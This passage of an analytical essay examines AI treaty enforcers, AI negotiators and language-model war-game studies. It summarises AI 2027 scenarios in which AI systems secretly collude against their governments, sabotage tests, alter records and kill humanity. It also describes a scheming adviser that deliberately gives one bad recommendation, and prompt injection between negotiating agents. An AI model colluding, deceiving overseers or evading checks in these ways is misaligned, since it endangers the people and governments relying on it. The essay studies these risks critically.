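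Even if A concedes everything now, B may still have reason to attack. In Fearon's fuller model, the states divide the prize afresh every year. Suppose this year's prize is worth 1, and both states value each later year's prize at 90 percent of the previous year's. If A concedes everything this year, B gets 1 now and at most another 0.9 from all later years, when A is stronger. If B fights now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning the whole prize every year. That stream is worth 10, so fighting is worth 4 minus the cost of the war. B should therefore attack if the war would cost it less than about two years of the whole prize.

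Fearon also describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead and unable to retaliate. Two states that could each disable the other's data centres in a surprise cyberattack would be in much the same position.

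### What AI might add

AI negotiators could search for deals much faster than diplomats. Two governments might trade concessions on chip exports, inspections, tariffs and territory in thousands of combinations, and people can examine only a few of them. Speed matters if the balance of power is shifting every month. But a loyal AI negotiator would keep its government's secrets and bluff when that helped, so faster bargaining alone would leave both of Fearon's problems in place: states have reasons to misrepresent what they know, and they may be unable to commit credibly to a deal.

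AI could do more about private information by checking secrets without revealing them. Japan could not show a Russian officer its war plans, because he would have remembered them. Two governments could instead agree on an AI inspector and examine it together. One government would give it secret records, and it would answer a single agreed question, such as whether a training run had exceeded a limit. Both sides would then watch it being erased. Each would still have to trust that the inspector had no hidden features and that the records were genuine.

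The most ambitious use of AI would be to enforce the treaty. In the worked example, B would wait if it could count on getting 0.4 next year. Even if B would get nothing should enforcement fail, waiting is still better than fighting now as long as B thinks the guarantee is at least 75 percent likely to hold. But the enforcer would have to restrain A after A had become much stronger, so an international office with no power over A's own machines would be of little use.

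*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, proposes such an enforcer in detail. The two countries' AI systems would design a new AI that put the treaty above any later order. The countries would then gradually replace their chips with ones that could run only this AI. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Each side might hide some data centres, but the treaty AI running on its own chips would help look for them.

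According to the scenario, designing an AI to uphold a treaty will be easy once researchers know how to align superintelligence, since they could align it to a treaty as readily as to any other instructions. The scenario predicts that replacing the chips will be harder.

### The treaties in *AI 2027*

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In both of its endings, the countries avoid war by adopting a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1.

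In the ending where the race continues, the leading American system, Agent-5, secretly pursues its own aims. So does the Chinese system, which recognises what Agent-5 is doing. In 2028 the two agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and an arms race follows. The systems then propose a way out, and in 2029 the governments agree to replace both with Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace their chips, and China does the same.

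The monitors can confirm that every chip runs Consensus-1, but Consensus-1 serves the aims of the two AI systems that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down a deceptive system and builds a more transparent line of successors. In December 2027, officials discuss a deal with China, including a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. They have most of the technical means to enforce one but do nothing, because neither government wants to appear to give in and neither believes the technology can guarantee the other's honesty.

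By the following summer, AI systems are steering the talks, the American one through earpieces and the Chinese one through custom laptops. The American system, Safer-4, is aligned and suspects that the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, isn't. American diplomats offer to prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if they can examine its weights, the numbers that make up the model. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then provide tests for China to run in its own data centres, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans point out that DeepCent-2 has been running the data centres' security and may have sabotaged the tests.

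DeepCent-2 then secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it does not care about China, and offers to betray it. The two agree to divide the resources of space roughly according to each side's power, with most going to Safer-4. They also write a generous public treaty to present to the Chinese government and design Consensus-1 to enforce both agreements. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its government only about the public treaty. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the suppression of mass protests and help bring down the government.

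In this happier ending, the treaty works for the country whose AI negotiator was loyal. The Chinese leaders get peace but then lose power through an arrangement their own AI made on their behalf. *AI 2027* presents both endings as forecasts rather than recommendations, and acknowledges that this one makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

In AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AI systems, two of them misaligned, negotiate a secret deal that gives the misaligned systems three quarters of space and reserves a quarter for the United States and its allies. A new Consensus-1 enforces both this deal and a public arms-control treaty. The author tried endings without such an enforcer, and one in which it served many nations, but found problems with each. He acknowledges taking the idea of an enforcer from *AI 2027*,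 so its reappearance here is not independent support for it.

*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, finds cooperation between the American and Chinese systems implausible because their power is so unequal and negotiation between them would be difficult. Unequal power is a weak objection, because in Fearon's model the weaker side gets a smaller share, as DeepCent-2 does. The difficulty of negotiating is a stronger one, because misaligned AI systems would have a commitment problem of their own. Each would do best by cooperating while it needed the other and then betraying it. In the follow-up, two of them cooperate at first because neither can seize power alone. Later they need Consensus-1 for the same reason the governments do.

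To collude against their governments, two AI systems would need a common interest, a private channel and a way to hold each other to a deal. Governments could try to deny them the private channel by recording every exchange and questioning isolated copies of each negotiator separately. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain exposes its deceptive system this way, because the copies can no longer coordinate and their lies contradict each other. But if governments let their AI systems design the treaty's enforcer together, the systems would gain both a channel and a way to hold each other to a deal.

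### How AI negotiators have performed

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI that played the board game Diplomacy, in which players control rival European powers, negotiate in private and can lie. Cicero predicted what the other players would do, chose its own moves, and used a language model to write messages that fitted its plan. Meta's researchers entered it anonymously in 40 games in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who played more than one game.

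Skill at the board game Diplomacy is limited evidence of skill at making treaties. Players need allies to do well, but *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes the game as zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is another's loss. A treaty to slow a dangerous race, by contrast, could leave everyone better off.

Researchers have since used Cicero to look for lies by comparing the moves a player proposes with those Cicero expects. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) treats a mismatch as a possible sign of deception, and tests the method on Meta's records of 40,000 games and 13 million messages. A government could use something similar to judge a rival's offers, but only while it could predict the rival's interests reasonably well.

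General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that larger models performed best and smaller ones played adequately.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a much larger test. They asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained about 120,000 times over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Warm agents reached more deals but got less from them, while dominant agents got more, as theories of human negotiation would predict. Prompt injection, in which one agent hides instructions in its messages in the hope that the other will obey them, also worked, which those theories did not predict. A rival could use it to make a government's negotiator give up its position,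 if that negotiator were vulnerable.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings without approving any deal themselves. Anthropic ran the market four times. In the one run whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about a fifth of the median price of $12.

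The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. In the worked example, the negotiator for a country that trails in AI might accept the worst share in the range, and its government might still be satisfied with the deal.

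These agents had little reason to fear that the other side would break an agreement. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied that problem with a board game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two players had to cross coloured squares by giving up coloured chips. On a quarter of the boards, each player needed chips that only the other had; on half, only one player did; and on the rest, neither did. In one version, a player could promise to use its own chips for the other's later moves and then break the promise.

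The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one type of contract, a separate AI judge turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player without enough chips scored zero. In another, the judge reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. Across six models and 80 boards, Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. The judge acted as Fearon's sheriff, but the experiment had advantages that rival states would lack: the researchers supplied the judge, neither player could tamper with it, and each model played against a copy of itself.

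Signing an agreement is also a poor measure of success. *TradeWar* (2026) simulates trade talks among several countries and tracks agreements through to their economic effects. In its tests, agents sometimes reached a consensus but failed to make a valid commitment or deliver on it, and sometimes carried out the terms but gained little.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), models representing nations exchange one short, non-binding message before each move, which makes their play more stable. This is encouraging for routine diplomacy, but promises may be less reliable when the stakes are higher. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but usually went further than it had signalled when they were high.

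Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so they probably understate how well AI can bargain. They provide much less evidence about loyalty, because neither *Project Deal* nor the contract experiment tested whether two agents would conspire against the people they represented, the most important failure in *AI 2027*.

### Who checks the enforcer

Joint design is meant to protect both the United States and China, because each country's AI systems would look for features that favoured the other country. But if a hidden feature suits both sets of systems, neither has any reason to report it.

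If each country's AI has a 20 percent chance of being secretly disloyal and the two risks are independent, there is a 4 percent chance that both are disloyal and a 36 percent chance that at least one is. One disloyal system is enough to ruin its own country, as China's leaders discover in *AI 2027*. The risks may not be independent, because rival developers use similar training methods and may steal from each other. In the follow-up scenario, China steals a misaligned American model, which then joins forces with China's own. If the two systems always failed together, the chance that both were disloyal would rise from 4 percent to 20 percent.

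People would find it hard to check the systems' work. In the same scenario, the American government orders two AI systems to examine each other. The honest one correctly concludes that the other is dangerous. The dishonest one has already altered its records, and it points out everything suspicious about the honest one. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The scenario is fictional, but it shows a real weakness in having AI systems check each other, since people must still decide which one to believe.

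The worked example gives a rough limit on how much of this risk states should accept. Suppose the enforcer might serve only itself and leave both countries with nothing. War now would give them 0.5 and 0.3, so the treaty must be worth at least 0.8 in total. Even with the best possible split, the chance of a corrupt enforcer must therefore be below 20 percent, which matches the countries' combined loss from war. They would lose far more than 0.2 in a nuclear war, which would justify accepting a riskier enforcer. But the limit would be lower if a corrupt enforcer might kill everyone, since that would be far worse than taking the prize.

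The larger difficulty is timing. The treaty enforcer in *AI 2027* becomes easy to design after someone has solved alignment, but emergency deference is a plan for people who have run out of time to confirm that their AI systems are aligned. If they can't tell whether those systems are loyal enough to run research, they can't tell whether the systems would design an honest enforcer. A project in this position might still get useful help with drafting and inspection, but it would have to decide whether to trust its AI before relying on a treaty the AI had made.

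### Whether a state would accept one

A government would have further reasons to refuse an enforcer that its rival had helped to build. The Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* turn down American inspectors because they reasonably fear a trick. Better lie detectors would not solve this problem, because China would distrust a detector built by American AI, and a disloyal Chinese AI could sabotage a Chinese one. The weaker country has more reason to worry because it is less able to find a hidden flaw. It is also more tempted to attack, so it is the country that most needs reassurance from the treaty.

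An enforcer that neither side can revoke also goes beyond emergency delegation. Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it, so it is not corrigible, and its authority has no end date. This hands relations between the two countries over to an AI, which would conflict with China's statement after the Shenzhen talks that AI should always remain under human control.

The governments could instead build an enforcer that they could change together but not separately. Each would give up the power to cheat, but people could still correct the enforcer's mistakes. This would fit much better with Greenblatt's aim of keeping the AI systems corrigible. However, it would work only if the enforcer obeyed joint orders. A government that benefited from a mistake could also veto the correction.

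Giving a treaty an expiry date would be risky. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended at the first attack. War was more likely when the game had a known end point. If peace is sure to end on a known date, each side has a reason to strike just before it, and then a reason to strike before the other does. Adding a third player also raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points, so a treaty that has to cover more than the United States and China may be more likely to fail.

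Fearon mentions that the rising state can solve this problem without an enforcer by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In the worked example, A would only need to keep its chance of winning at or below 0.8, perhaps by sharing chips or research with B. It would have to do so before B lost patience, and be willing to help a rival with the technology they both feared.

The states could also rely on cruder checks that people can carry out. An appendix to *AI 2027* calls switching off the chips the most reliable option, because an inspector can see whether a machine is running without trusting any AI. A country that secretly kept 5 percent of its computing power could do research at only about 5 percent of the former speed, although over time whichever side hid more would gain an advantage. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up, the governments have to shut down about 90 percent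 of the world's AI computing power while they wait for chips that can run Consensus-1, which take nearly a year to make in sufficient numbers.

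## AI systems in military planning: the argument from speed and the record in simulated crises

A government that cannot get a treaty it trusts has to prepare for war, and Greenblatt lists military planning among the jobs AI systems might take over in an emergency. The main argument for letting them do it is speed, but in experiments where language models ran simulated countries, they often escalated.

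### The argument from speed

Suppose 60 drones will reach a military base in ten minutes. The officer needs 30 seconds to decide whether each one is hostile, so he or she can check only 20. An automatic defence system could classify all 60 at once. If it were wrong about one in twenty, it would make three mistakes, while the officer would leave 40 drones unexamined. Requiring a person to approve every shot would lead to deaths here without making the defence any more careful.

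Speed also matters in choosing targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and identifies possible targets. Using it, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand had in the Iraq war. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. The commanders still made the decisions. As the machines get faster, human decision time becomes a larger share of the delay, as Greenblatt expects in AI research.

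A rival that cut out this delay would gain an edge. If one army revises its plans once a day and its opponent does so every hour, the slower army may be acting on information that is a day old. An intelligence explosion would make the problem worse, because new weapons might appear faster than staff officers could learn what they did. A government could strongly prefer human command and still conclude that it would lose a war by insisting on it.

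Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument about weapons in February 2026. According to *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026), he said on CBS that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves against adversaries who had used them first. This is a last-resort argument because it depends on what the adversary has already done. But an outsider can rarely tell whether a weapon's software waits for a human order, so a government may have to guess whether an adversary has already used fully autonomous weapons.

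Faster planning also gives only a limited advantage when both sides have nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Faster planning could win battles and might matter a great deal in a war with a weaker country, but it would not make it safe to attempt total victory over China or the United States.

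### Planning, recommending, commanding and nuclear release

How much the argument from speed proves depends on which job the AI would do.

| Job | What the AI does | Time people usually have | If the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Prepares options, forecasts and supply plans | Days to months | Staff may find the mistake before anyone acts on it |
| Recommending | Advises a commander on what to do now | Minutes to days | The commander may reject the advice or follow it without noticing |
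| Commanding | Gives orders to forces or fires weapons | Seconds to hours | People find out afterwards |
| Nuclear release | Decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Minutes, or much longer if the weapons would survive an attack | Nobody can undo it |

The drone defence is a form of command, and the argument from speed is strongest there because time is short, the possible harm is limited, and people can decide beforehand what the system may shoot at and where. Kahn and colleagues see this kind of advance decision in Israel's use of Lavender, a system that searched databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If they are right, the most important human decision was setting the confidence threshold.

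People usually have enough time to check military plans, so delegating planning to AI would only make sense if AI plans better. People may be unable to tell whether it does, because long-range strategy is hard to check.

Speed is a weaker reason to delegate nuclear release to AI systems if a country has missile submarines hidden at sea. Those submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so the country's leaders have time to find out whether a reported attack is real. Speed matters more for a country that could lose its whole arsenal or government in the first strike.

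Another argument for automating nuclear release is that it makes threats more credible. *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may have this effect because people have less control over them. But the effect exists only if leaders really cannot stop the system. A government that wanted this advantage would have to deliberately give up the final say, which emergency delegation is supposed to preserve.

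### Early experiments with simulated countries

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the nations could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. In each game, a single model played all eight nations. The researchers tested five models in three situations (peace, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

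They scored every action for escalation, from −2 for a step toward peace to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none moved significantly toward peace over the two weeks. The nations also built up their militaries in every situation, even though disarming would have improved their political stability. GPT-3.5 escalated the most of the four models with safety training. Its average daily score in the peaceful situation rose from about 10 to 26, and roughly one in 500 of its actions there was nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

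The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, and about 7 percent of its actions were nuclear. The reason it generated for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues note that GPT-4-Base is not representative of deployed models, but also that safety training seems fairly easy to reverse. A state would have a reason to reverse that training if it got in the way during a war.

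These models are now very old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 with 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied that users could fix much of the problem. They repeated the peaceful version of the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and added fewer than fifty words asking it to think privately about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 percent and the nuclear strikes stopped. Reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero cut the score by 48 percent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

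The result is useful, but it rests on one model and ten games for each change. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they could not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, so an adviser who always recommended surrender would have scored very well. If fifty words can halve a model's aggression, a frightened commander or a successful hacker might be able to double it with a similarly short text.

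### Comparing models with experts

None of those games shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 214 national-security experts, who played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in two rounds. In the first, they set rules for using a new AI weapon against a crowd of Chinese militia boats. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed some of the crews, and the teams planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams facing the same choices, with 80 games for each set-up.

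The models' responses were broadly similar to the experts' but differed on many actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The more capable models were therefore less like the experts, though this alone doesn't make their choices worse.

In the first round, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. These results give little support to the view that the models are uniformly aggressive.

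| Team | Aggressive in round two after an aggressive first round | Aggressive in round two after a de-escalatory first round |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The experts were hardly doves, but a cautious start held them back more than it did the models. GPT-4 came close to them.

In the briefing, the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the researchers included these priorities than when they left them out, so a commander who added them partly to prevent a war would have made one more likely. The researchers also described every member of some simulated teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, which made no significant difference to any model's choices.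 The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, in what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", so a president who consulted several of them to get a range of opinions would rarely have got one.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers resembling the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

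At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In more than 600 choices, the models never chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down a quarter of the time.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
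|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models because they exploited its restraint. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. In one game it behaved cautiously for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before time ran out.

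Three of the games with deadlines reached all-out nuclear war, one of them because Gemini chose it. Payne attributes the other two to random accidents in the simulation, which raised the escalation above the level GPT-5.2 had chosen, although some of his footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. Either way, GPT-5.2 had already escalated close to the top of the scale.

The effect of deadlines matters because emergency delegation by definition happens under a deadline. A project that tested its AI in unhurried exercises, found it peaceful and put it in charge during the last weeks of a race might then see it behave as GPT-5.2 did in the second set of games. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

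The rules of the game also explain part of the escalation. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, so a concession usually meant losing ground. A large enough lead won the game. The models were also told that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. No one dies in a simulated nuclear strike, and a human player who only wanted to win might have behaved in much the same way.

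*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models from American and Chinese developers chose among fixed answers. The researchers varied the country and the wording and repeated each question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats to use them were much more common, making up 8 to 22 percent of responses depending on the model.

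The models often answered the same crisis question differently across runs. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also used nuclear weapons most. The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31 percent of responses for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

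Jensen and colleagues also asked the models about arms control, and the answers complicate the hope that AI negotiators would make treaties easier. Gemini and GLM-4.7 declined to cooperate about 70 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never used a nuclear weapon in the crisis scenarios, refused arms control more often than five of the other seven models. But in a small follow-up, the researchers let the models reject the listed answers. The models did so in 14 of 24 responses on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions, as a diplomat probably would. The original questions could not capture this answer because they only let the models cooperate or refuse.

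### How far the games can be trusted

The wording or language of a prompt can change a model's decision to launch a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which a nuclear strike always won and the opponent could not retaliate. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised the launch rate to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent.

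Touchent suggests that reasoning in Japanese draws on a language shaped by the memory of nuclear attack. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since he could not examine the training data. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language, even when they had nothing to gain. The prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game, partly because some models refuse to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. It did not mention civilians, and it stated that the models' leaders expected them to win. The launches may therefore reflect indifference to mass death, or they may be a response to the game framing.

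Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, simulated the dispute over Greenland by having eight models play 3,604 games as six parties, including the United States, Denmark and Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its usual level. Both kinds of prompt describe real features of the dispute, so a government could not avoid the problem just by writing a neutral briefing, because it would still have to decide which facts to put first.

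Other designs produce peaceful results. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), language models proposed moves and judged outcomes in a version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a standard method from game theory then picked each side's best course. Of the 60 runs, 93 percent ended in de-escalation. The real crisis also ended peacefully, and the models' training data very likely included accounts of it, so the results may reflect that history rather than any tendency toward restraint.

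Even a perfect record in such tests would be weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a model launches with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it never launches in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest launch rate reasonably consistent with a clean record, roughly 3/*n*. Claude's 30 peaceful runs in Japanese are therefore compatible with a true launch rate of nearly 10 percent. To show that a system would start a nuclear war in fewer than one crisis in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 clean runs, all resembling the crises it would really face. The large number of responses in the nuclear benchmark does not meet this need, because they come from only 151 scenarios.

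Most of the studies also lack a human baseline. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models', and Payne ran no games with human players. He compares his results with history, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but real leaders faced consequences that a simulation lacks. Lamparth and colleagues cite older research in which nuclear use increased when American planners replaced human players with computer models. This suggests that models do use nuclear weapons more often than people, but it does not show that today's best AI systems would differ from people in the same way. Those systems are already more capable than the newest models in these experiments.

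The experiments show that a model's restraint can disappear when someone changes the deadline, the language or a few sentences of the briefing, and often when someone asks the same question again. They do not establish that AI is more warlike than a president. When a system is used for planning and advice, this unreliability is a reason to run it many times and treat disagreement between the runs as a warning. It is a much more serious fault in command, where the system gets only one run. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that no method yet exists for verifying that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation in military use.

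### Whether people would catch bad advice

One response to these results is to have AI recommend actions and people decide whether to take them. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who act on an AI's proposals with little thought effectively leave it in charge. Relying too much on a machine's advice is called automation bias, and it includes both following bad advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

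Wrongly overruling a machine can be just as deadly as wrongly trusting one. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to find out how future officers behave. The cadets had to identify a military target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education, and were better at adjusting how much they trusted the advice.

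This is mildly encouraging and suggests that training helps. But the cadets volunteered for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, in exchange for a little course credit. They weren't tired, frightened or under fire. Cadets also differ from the public in more than their training, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

Evidence from civilian work supports this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on work that fitted their jobs, and the studies that found bias among experts in similar conditions found much less of it. People seem to check a machine's output more carefully when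 they know the subject and care about the answer.

This problem grows as the systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one system gives bad advice ten times in a hundred and an alert officer catches eight of the ten, so two mistakes get through. A better system gives bad advice once in a hundred, but the officer has relaxed and catches only a fifth of its mistakes, so an average of 0.8 per hundred get through. The better system is safer overall, even though the officer now prevents very few mistakes.

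That reasoning holds only if the mistakes are accidental. A scheming system could give excellent advice for months, then deliberately give one bad recommendation when it mattered most, and nobody would check it because of its good record. Under time pressure, requiring a commander to sign each recommendation could then provide very little protection, because the commander would be deferring to the AI while officially in charge.

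### Official promises of human control

Governments have committed most clearly to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use them. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some form of this commitment, all but North Korea and Israel.

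These promises cover the final decision but not most of what leads to it. A president could order a launch because an AI system reported incoming missiles and ranked immediate retaliation as the best option, and still technically keep the promise. Jensen and colleagues similarly warn that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers even if people keep the power to decide.

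Promises about other military uses are broader and weaker. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues report that it urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. The declaration does not require a person to approve each attack.

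After the Shenzhen summit, Scott Bessent described an unwritten agreement to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. It would go much further than the Lima statement because it would cover planning and command as well as nuclear release. But without a text, nobody outside the talks can say whether China understood it the same way. Even a written agreement would be hard to verify, because a software update could remove the requirement for human approval overnight.

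The US government and Anthropic have also disagreed over who may set limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's position is compatible with Amodei's remark on CBS, since a company can think autonomous weapons may be necessary one day and still object to its current model running them.

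The courts have so far disagreed. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

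The government's worry is reasonable, because an army cannot depend on a system that a private company might alter during a war. But the developer would need that same ability to correct the model if it turned out to be scheming. Greenblatt wants AI systems to be corrigible to a group of people or an institution, and the dispute shows how hard it may be to agree on which one. A company that planned to let its AI organise a national defence would need the government's forces to carry out the plan, and the government may insist on giving the orders.

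Company rules are a fragile limit on military use. A January 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all prohibited military uses of their models. The Intercept reported that same year that OpenAI had deleted its ban. A government that dislikes one developer's conditions can also buy from another, so one company's refusal may only delay the delegation of command.

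## The argument for keeping people in charge, and the reply to it

Most objections to military delegation concern reliability, and better AI might resolve them. Some critics would object even if AI made better decisions than any general or president, because they think people are entitled to run their own affairs, even badly. If they are right, a project cannot justify deferring to AI systems just by showing that the systems would do the job well.

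### Inevitability and consent

Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026) attacks the belief that AI will inevitably take over the direction of society. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He adapted it from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people in the industry share this belief because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good.

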